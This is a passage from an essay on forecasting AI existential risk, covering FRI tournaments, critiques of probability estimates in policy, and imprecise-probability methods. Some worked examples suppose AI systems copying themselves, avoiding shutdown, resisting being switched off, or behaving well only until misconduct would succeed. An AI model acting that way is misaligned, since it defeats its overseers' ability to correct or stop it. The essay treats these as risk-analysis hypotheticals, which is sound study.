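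The model favours speculation partly because it assumes that the underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero. With car accidents, an underwriter who consistently overestimates or underestimates the damage will eventually find out. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no such check on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which might stop the writers from judging their own scenarios. But details can make a scenario seem more believable even though each one makes it less probable, so an underwriter might still overestimate the risk of a vivid scenario. An underwriter could also underestimate the risk by pricing only the exact scenario when the concern is everything similar to it. The approach is also better suited to disasters that insurers could pay for than to human extinction.

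No matter how many rounds they complete, the total leaves out scenarios nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that someone who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what remains. The rounds could serve as a rough check on this. If the tenth round still produces scenarios that the underwriters find as likely as those from the first, the list is far from complete. If the new scenarios become rare and far-fetched, either the list is nearly complete or the writers have run out of ideas.

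## Asking forecasters and experts

A model that multiplies steps needs a probability for each step, and these probabilities mostly come from people's judgement. Bates got his from 42 people with an interest in AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts and whom to ask for them, has put in much more effort. It chose people for their expertise or forecasting record, gave them months to argue, and rewarded them for good answers.

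### The 2022 tournament

FRI ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI and nuclear war. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, says the tournament gave prizes for good written reasons.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then. For questions about years after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and were scored on how accurate those predictions were. The hope is that someone with no better way to guess other people's answers will try to work out the truth and expect them to do the same.

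The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median forecasts for AI were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

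The groups' forecasts differed by a factor of 200 for 2030 but only by a factor of eight for 2100. They also overlapped. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, below the superforecasters' median, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, although the expert figure comes from only five people. This would favour the low estimates if skill at reciprocal scoring correlated with accuracy about the distant future, but there is little evidence that it does. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests this may be because superforecasters are a small community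 who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

Part of the disagreement was about timing. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. On this assumption, the median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so the gap shrank from a factor of nine to little more than two. The comparison is rough because the later questions did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction.

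When asked to divide $10,000 among efforts to reduce various existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. FRI suggests this was because they saw work on AI as underfunded.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes FRI's second attempt, in April and May 2023, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, whom FRI found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the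 sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they hadn't changed their forecasts because of the arguments they heard.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But the concerned group began its account of its own view with the claim that humanity survives only if many things go right, and one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of that view left this out. In Carlsmith's model, by contrast, many things have to go wrong before there is a catastrophe.

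Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions due to be resolved by about 2030 whose answers would change people's minds the most. A strong one was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But FRI expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

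An invented example shows why one observation can resolve so little of a disagreement. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% gives such a finding a 10% chance and says it would raise her estimate to 1%. A concerned participant at 20% gives it a 70% chance and says it would raise his to 24%. If testers make the finding, the gap grows from 20 points to 23, although the sceptic's estimate has risen eightfold. If they don't, her estimate must fall to about 0.02% and his to about 11% to be consistent with their earlier answers, which leaves a gap of 11 points. Rosenberg and colleagues add that if some question were likely to settle most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

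The two groups' longer-term expectations explained more of their disagreement. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would beat humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the sceptics gave 30%. So the sceptics weren't especially confident that things would go well, but they expected any disaster to take much longer.

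Sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large animals when humans arrived, the comparison Freitas-Groff gave most weight. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader thought its position required such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why, whereas a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign.

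### The case against using such numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. But they argue that a government that uses one to justify restrictions, for instance on releasing AI models openly, owes an explanation to the people those restrictions burden. They say this explanation has to come from whoever produced the number, and they think only past cases, a theory, or trust in the forecaster's judgement can convince a sceptic.

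Like Yudkowsky, Narayanan and Kapoor trust past cases when much the same process produces the old events and the new one. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses, which is good enough for selling insurance. Choosing a reference class is harder for a political event such as Greece leaving the euro, which someone could class as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI differs from these cases only in degree, but they think comparisons with animal extinctions or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This goes too far, since even a small credence that the animal comparison is a good guide sets a minimum for the estimate.

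When an event has no recorded cases, forecasters can use a theory instead. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Norton would presumably accept the extrapolation, because the same physics governs small and large asteroids. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must do about as many computations as a human brain, but this assumption is much less well supported than the physics of asteroid impacts, and it doesn't address loss of control.

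Forecasters are left with judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that tournament participants gave for their forecasts and found ordinary speculation. For example, participants suggested that an AI system might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Participants had no special evidence or models for such questions.

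People who defend these forecasts reply that everybody who discusses policy makes predictions anyway, and that words like "negligible" and "serious" mean different things to different people. Numbers also make it easier to catch inconsistencies that phrases like "very unlikely" can hide. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in a million. She also thinks there is a 2% chance that testers will soon find a system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and says that finding one would raise her estimate to 1 in 1,000. Her current estimate should then be at least 0.02 × 0.001, or 1 in 50,000.

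Probabilities can also be useful for events without an obvious reference class. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus, as a group, gave a 34% probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they gave 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But those forecasters could follow the news from the border, and the question was settled within weeks. The example shows that judgement can work without a clear reference class when good evidence keeps arriving. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts lack such evidence.

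### Measuring skill on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other subjects is no reason to trust a forecast about AI that she can't explain. They give the example of someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe her, because being good at forecasting elections doesn't make her good at forecasting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a statistical argument that records can't reveal who overestimates rare events.

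Imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that she never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, each would need on the order of a trillion.

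The numbers are this large because F's advantage is tiny compared with the effect of luck. G is wrong on only 1% of her questions, and not by much. Her average logarithmic penalty over all questions is worse than F's by about 0.000025, while luck typically moves the penalty on a single question by about 0.5. The effect of luck on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate leaves out some constants. Including them gives about two billion forecasts from each forecaster for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score.

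However, most of this difficulty comes from giving F and G different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is 1% or more, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison. An evaluator then needs only about 100,000 questions under either scoring rule, and the two scores differ on only about 1,000 of them. The evaluator could save time by asking only about rare events.

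She could also test G alone, by collecting all the events to which G gave a 1% chance and counting how many happened, as Brier did for rain. If G says "1%" about 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance that none would happen is only 5%. So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to say that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

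But the test gets harder as the probabilities get smaller. Telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million takes about 30,000 unrelated questions. Those questions would also have to be about events that people can observe soon, such as bank failures or earthquakes, so the evaluator would still need a reason to think that forecasters who are careful about bank failures are also careful about AI. The aliens example is therefore a better argument than F and G.

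Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring raises estimates. They conclude that a forecaster with a range in mind should report something near the top of it, because the logarithmic rule penalizes a mistaken 0% so severely. Suppose she divides her belief equally between 0.01% and 1%. Her best report is the average, about 0.5%, which is fifty times the lower figure. But that average is her credence, as 0.4 was Anna's, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration. Their objection is stronger for someone like Ben, who has a range but no weights to average over it.

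Apart from scoring, they expect inflated estimates because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. This seems plausible, though it can't explain why the superforecasters' estimates were so low.

### Decisions that can't wait

The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at NASA estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Managers had to decide whether to launch without large trials to show who was right.

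In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that people deciding what to do about AI are in a similar position to risk managers, who usually have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. They can't avoid choosing when doing nothing is one of the options. Price holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species.

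Price therefore puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to set the risk aside. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on anyone who wants to restrict AI, so they decline to discuss whether forecasters might be underestimating the risk. It is reasonable to worry about ignoring a real danger, as Price does, and about limiting people's freedom because of an imaginary one, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but we can't derive a credence from either worry.

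Price considers the objection that his principle would let anyone block anything by claiming that it could cause a big enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but those probabilities are in dispute. The principle also applies to every option, including restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such restrictions are likely to increase existential risk, and if there is even a small chance that they are right, Price has to count that against restrictions.

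A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that this claim is itself a prediction about existential risk. If such predictions are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. Low estimates in general have this problem, because nobody can check the skill of a forecaster who says one in a million any more than the skill of one who says 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader agreed, but thought that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

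Governments often prepare for events without agreeing on how likely they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, recommends treating AI forecasts the way defence planners treat possible wars. Planners choose plausible, serious scenarios and work out responses. Exact probabilities then matter less, though planners with a limited budget still have to decide which scenarios deserve the most money.

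Even an accurate probability might not help much in deciding what to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that we can know an event has a 20% chance of happening and still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this problem was especially difficult for AI. We can ask how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. But companies already try to make AI systems controllable because customers want systems that follow instructions, so it isn't clear what "if nobody tries" would mean for AI.

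### How the forecasts on AI turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. The AI questions included four about benchmarks. Three were about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The fourth was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

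| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on these four questions, superforecasters by more. But both overestimated progress on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both cases, which made them more accurate on the AI benchmarks but less accurate on hydrogen. Their better results on the benchmarks may partly reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI.

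Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI says this was partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This weakens the argument that concerned experts should worry if they can't persuade people with good forecasting records. If assuming that little will change is enough to score well on most short-term questions, a good record doesn't show that the assumption is safe to make about AI.

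FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score an AI system would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two, so solving three more problems was enough to put the model four years ahead of the experts' forecast.

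In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the medians for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. (Naam's figure for the same model is 4 hours.)

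The median expert's forecast implies that the horizon would double about every 216 days, which is slower than any of the rates METR had published in January:

| Method | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours |
| METR's trend since 2019 (196 days) | 3.7 hours |
| METR's trend since 2023 (131 days) | 5.8 hours |

METR calculated those rates for 50% horizons, but it expects 80% horizons to grow at a similar pace. People with access to the chart apparently expected the trend to flatten, the same mistake participants made about AI in 2022.

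Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on some questions. They thought an AI system would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

They had also changed their minds since the summer of 2025, when the panel first rated how important AI would be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Nine months later, the average rating had risen by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. The changes are small, but they suggest that new results can persuade people who weren't persuaded by months of argument in 2022.

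The panel's results are easy to misread. FRI first reported a 28% chance of a "slow progress" scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the question had asked which of several scenarios would best match reality. The best match may still be a poor one, so 28% was not the probability that the scenario would happen. FRI agreed to correct the wording.

### From near-term progress to much more capable systems

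The tournament was partly meant to find out whether people who forecast the near future accurately have distinctive views about long-term risks. So far, FRI has found that accuracy on the 38 questions has close to zero correlation with estimates of any of those risks. This is weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because there were only 38 questions and many weren't about AI. But it does mean that neither side can claim to have the better forecasters.

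Superforecasters have earned their reputation by forecasting events a short time ahead. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. But a forecast made in 2022 about 2100 covers a period almost a hundred times longer than 300 days.

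Forecasting skill doesn't always carry over even to questions that look similar. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on standard questions, and one won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when FRI tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The extinction estimates that assume AGI by 2070 also answer conditional questions. Human forecasters may not share this weakness, but their records on standard questions can't rule it out.

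Suppose we ignore this problem and use the four benchmark results to decide whom to trust about extinction. Someone who begins with equal trust in the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% has a credence of about 1.7%. The experts thought each result two to four times as probable as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1 and raise her credence to just under 3%. But all four probably reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress. If she counts them as a single result favouring the experts by 3 to 1, her credence rises to 2.3%. So even if skill transfers perfectly, the near-term record can't quite double her estimate. It also gives her no reason to think that the truth lies between the two medians.

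Near-term accuracy is most useful for forecasting when powerful systems will arrive. A superforecaster from the 2022 tournament who became certain of AGI by 2070, but kept her other views, would raise her estimate of the risk from AI from about 0.2% to 1%. An expert would go from 2% to 6%, still six times as high as the superforecaster. In the follow-up study, the two groups already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, but their estimates of existential catastrophe by then differed by a factor of more than 160. They disagreed about what the systems would aim at, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is little evidence of good judgment on any of these questions.

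Rosenberg and colleagues found that benchmark progress and near-term economic effects were mostly poor cruxes. The sceptics said new lethal technologies, or AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, would change their views more. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was at least close to harmful power-seeking, and asking the same 22 people again would show whether it changed their views.

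## Sets of probabilities in place of single numbers

At the end of FRI's second study, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. A reader who sees no reason to trust one group more than the other could average the two and get about 10%, or could instead hold an imprecise credence that runs from 0.12% to 20%. Methods for reasoning with such a credence are well developed, though philosophers disagree about whether anyone should have one.

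### How a representor works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a representor to a committee. Each member is a probability distribution that assigns an exact number to every claim, and the person holds only the opinions that all the members share. Our reader therefore thinks catastrophe is less likely than a fair coin landing heads, but she has no opinion on whether it is more likely than rolling a double six (a 2.8% chance).

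The interval is only a summary of the set. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone's credences in drawing blue and in drawing yellow might each run from 0 to 2/3. The two intervals alone would allow both colours to have a probability of zero, although 60 of the marbles are blue or yellow. The set doesn't allow this, because the probabilities of blue and yellow add up to 2/3 in every distribution it contains.

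A set of probabilities can also preserve agreement that averaging loses. Suppose one group gives each of two steps to catastrophe a 1/3 chance, another gives each 2/3, and both think the steps are independent. The chance that both steps happen is 1/9 for the first group and 4/9 for the second, which average to about 28%. But the average chance of each step is 1/2, so if the steps were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. The steps are therefore not independent under the averaged probabilities. That is correct for someone unsure which group is right, because the first step happening would be evidence for the more pessimistic group, but it misrepresents the groups' shared view that the steps are independent.

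To learn from evidence, the person applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and collects the results. Under the two hypotheses from the discussion of experiments, AI systems behave well either at every level of capability (A) or only until misconduct would succeed (B). Someone whose credence in A runs from 10% to 80% sees a test result ten times as probable under A as under B. The lowest odds rise from 1/9 to 10/9 and the highest from 4 to 40, so her credence now runs from 53% to 98%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises the range to between 92% and 99.8%. A clean test of a system too weak to gain by misbehaving would leave her original range of 10% to 80% unchanged, because that result is equally probable under A and B.

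If she starts from 0 to 1, however, she can't learn anything this way. Evidence that moves one distribution's probability for A from one in a million to about one in 100,000 moves another's from one in ten million to about one in a million. However strong the evidence, some distributions in the set started close enough to 0 or 1 to remain near there, so her range is still 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley, who wrote an influential book on imprecise probabilities, accepted it as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and pointed out that people who start with slightly less ignorance can reach sensible conclusions. Susanna Rinard concludes that 0 to 1 is never a legitimate starting point. Others would discard any distribution under which the evidence was extremely improbable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody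 has worked out the details.

A forecaster with precise credences can rank any list of dangers by likelihood, but one with imprecise credences will have gaps in the ranking, and these can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two steps a 50% chance but has no idea how they are related. The chance that both happen could be anything from 0, if each prevents the other, to 50%, if they always occur together. She could get 25% by assuming that they are independent, but her evidence doesn't support that assumption.

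### An interval from a record of non-events

Laplace's rule of succession begins with one distribution over the unknown chance of an event. In 1996 Walley published a version that begins with a set of them. Let t be a distribution's probability for the event in the first case, and let s be the number of cases that this starting probability is worth. After k events in n cases, the distribution gives the next case a probability of

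(k + st)/(n + s).

Laplace's rule sets s to 2 and t to 1/2. Walley also fixes s but includes every t between 0 and 1, so the credence runs from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

| Record | Laplace | Walley, s = 1 | Walley, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 50% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 20 cases, no events | 4.5% | 0 to 4.8% | 0 to 9.1% |
| 20 cases, one event | 9.1% | 4.8% to 9.5% | 4.5% to 13.6% |
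| 200 cases, no events | 0.50% | 0 to 0.50% | 0 to 0.99% |

The width of the interval, s/(n + s), depends only on the number of cases, not their outcomes. As cases accumulate without an event, the upper bound falls but the lower bound stays at zero. When s is 2, Laplace's rule always gives the midpoint. The interval for a long run of future cases can still be very wide. After 200 harmless AI models, the chance that at least one of the next 200 causes a catastrophe ranges from 0 to 75%, while Laplace's rule gives 50%.

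Walley's forecaster starts with a range of 0 to 1 for the probability that the event occurs in the next case. She can still learn because s limits how much weight any distribution in her set gives to its starting estimate relative to the data. Someone has to choose s, however. After twenty cases without the event, the top of the range falls to 9% if s is 2, but only to 33% if s is 10.

The forecaster must also choose which cases to count, though this choice is less visible. Imagine that operators have switched off 20 AI systems without resistance, all of them too weak to have resisted successfully, and that a company now builds one that could succeed. If the new system is exchangeable with the old ones, the credence that it will resist runs from 0 to 9%. If it isn't, there are no relevant cases, so n is zero and the credence runs from 0 to 1. The formula can't be used to determine which of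 these situations applies.

Even with every value of t included, the twenty-first system is exchangeable with the first twenty under every distribution in the set, so the set leaves out the hypothesis that systems are docile only while weak. Suppose the forecaster allows a 10% chance that the record is irrelevant, and in that case her credence in resistance ranges from 0 to 1. The top of her interval rises to 0.9 × 9.1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 18%. If she thinks the chance of irrelevance could be as high as 50%, the top is 55%. Walley's method is therefore an improvement for someone who trusts the record and doesn't want to choose a starting probability, but it doesn't help her decide whether to trust the record.

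### Why the kind of evidence might matter

The main philosophical argument for imprecise credences comes from James Joyce, who distinguishes the balance of the evidence from its weight. Suppose you have watched one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses. You know only that a second coin came from a factory that makes coins with every possible bias. The evidence about both coins is balanced, but you have much more of it about the first. With precise credences, you would probably give heads 0.5 for both. Joyce would keep 0.5 for the first coin and use the range from 0 to 1 for the second, because having no reason to favour heads is different from having a reason to think heads and tails equally likely.

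The idea of weight goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who noted in 1921 that new evidence can raise or lower a probability but always gives us more to base it on. He also argued that we cannot put a number on the probability of every argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts.

Joyce also gives an example of how much a precise credence commits someone to. If you spread your belief evenly over the second coin's possible biases, as Laplace would, then every number of heads from 0 to 100 in a hundred tosses is equally likely. The chance of fewer than 17 heads is therefore 17/101, which is 1/606 higher than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether you really know enough about the coin to call it a mistake to bet $100 on the die instead (quoted in Carr 2019, *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*).

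Defenders of precise credences reply that such credences can already represent the weight of evidence. After one more head, Laplace's rule raises the probability of heads from 50% to 50.5% for the familiar coin and from 50% to 67% for the mystery coin. Anna's wide distribution works the same way. This is a good reply about learning, but before that toss both probabilities are 50%, so bets on the two coins are still valued equally.

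Many people don't treat such bets as equal. With Ellsberg's urn, they often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose chances they know. No precise credences fit both choices if people maximise their expected winnings, because the first choice requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. These choices show how people behave rather than how they ought to, and some people may just suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

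Imprecise credences seem more useful where the principle of indifference gives several answers. Someone who can't choose between the three answers for van Fraassen's cubes can answer with the range "1/8 to 1/2". Jake Chandler has turned this into a general argument. A climate scientist who knows nothing about how long ice stays in clouds also knows nothing about how fast it falls. The two quantities are inverses, so an even spread over the first is uneven over the second. No single distribution can express ignorance of both, but a large enough set can.

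Scarce evidence doesn't always call for a wide interval, though. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) points out that we have almost no evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but we should obviously be close to 50% confident that it was. Norton could explain this by the fact that a single birth turns an even total into an odd one. Elga contrasts this case with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. We have no comparable reason to assign a particular probability to the next object being toothpaste. Forecasting a kind of AI system that nobody has built seems more like predicting the next object from the bag than guessing whether the number of births was even.

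A wide interval can also come from conflicting evidence rather than scarce evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses told you that a coin was biased, one saying towards heads and the other towards tails, you would have more evidence than before, but your interval might still be wide. Joyce's distinction is a good reason to want something richer than a single number, but you can't simply read the weight of the evidence from the width of an interval.

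### Evidence that widens a credence

The philosopher Roger White devised a case in which learning something makes a credence less precise. Suppose Ben's credence in a claim X runs from 10% to 70%. White knows whether X is true. He takes a fair coin and writes "X" on one side and "not X" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin's original markings, so Ben can read the writing but can't tell which side is heads. Then he tosses it.

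Before Ben looks at the coin, his credence in heads is 50%. If he sees "X" facing up, he knows the coin landed heads if X is true and tails if X is false. His credence in heads must then equal his credence in X, which runs from 10% to 70%. If he sees "not X", his credence in heads runs from 30% to 90%. Either way, looking at the coin replaces a precise credence with an imprecise one, an effect called dilation.

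White objects that Ben seems to have learned nothing about how the coin landed. Ben also knows in advance that he will lose his precise credence of 50% whatever he sees. According to van Fraassen's reflection principle, people's present credences should match the credences they expect to have later, so Ben apparently should give up the 50% before he looks.

The best reply is that the writing is relevant. Someone certain of X would know from it how the coin had landed, and someone 70% confident of X would become 70% confident of heads. The writing is irrelevant only to a person whose credence in X is exactly 50%, and Ben doesn't have that credence. Each distribution in his set obeys the reflection principle. One that gives X a probability of 0.7 gives heads 0.7 after "X" and 0.3 after "not X", which average 0.5. The puzzle comes from looking only at the ends of the interval, which don't show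 that each distribution's probability of heads moves in opposite directions in the two cases.

Several people with different precise credences in X would all give heads 50% before the toss and disagree about it afterwards, without any of them making a mistake. This seems to answer the charge that dilation is irrational, though it is still odd that Ben can predict the disagreement. Ben's interval for heads widens as he gains evidence, so this is another case where a wider interval does not mean less weight of evidence.

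### Two bets and two rules for choosing

With a precise credence, people can choose the option with the highest expected value, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. With a set of distributions, an option has a range of expected values, so people need another rule. One, called maximality, rules out an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Under a more cautious rule, people choose the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.

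Elga argues that no rule works, using a pair of bets on some claim H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Sally will be offered A and then immediately B. She knows this in advance, cares only about money, and won't change her mind about H in between. Accepting both bets guarantees her $5.

Anyone with a precise credence in H accepts at least one of the bets. A has a positive expected value if the credence is below 60%, and B does if it is above 40%. Sally's credence runs from 10% to 80%:

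| What she accepts | Expected value if H has a 10% chance | Expected value if H has an 80% chance | Worst expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Only A | $12.50 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Only B | −$7.50 | $10 | −$7.50 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If Sally applies maximality to one bet at a time, she may refuse both. Some distributions favour accepting A and others favour refusing it, so maximality allows either choice, and the same goes for B. Elga finds it absurd that Sally can end up with nothing when she could have had $5.

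Sally could instead apply maximality to the four complete plans. Accepting both bets is better than accepting neither under every distribution, so maximality rules out accepting neither and allows the other three plans. But suppose she plans to accept only B, refuses A, and then hesitates over B. B is optional when considered alone, so maximality gives her no reason to keep to the plan. Elga argues that she can't have such a reason, because she could have refused B if she had never been offered A, and B's payoffs and her beliefs about H are the same in both cases.

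Elga also rejects the idea that making a choice narrows a person's credence. On that view, refusing A would narrow Sally's credence to between 60% and 80%, and she would then have to accept B. The same view implies that someone who put on a raincoat would have to become more confident of rain. Finally, Elga considers having Sally bet as if her credence were 45%, the midpoint of her original range. She would then pay at most $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. Elga asks how her evidence could justify a price of exactly $45 if it can't justify a credence of exactly 45%.

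In a correction to his paper, *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga accepts that his argument does not defeat the cautious rule if Sally thinks ahead. If she accepts A, she will then accept B, because holding both is worth $5 for certain, while holding only A has a worst expected value of −$5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too and end up with $0. She therefore accepts A and then B. If she applied the rule to each bet separately, without thinking ahead, she would refuse both.

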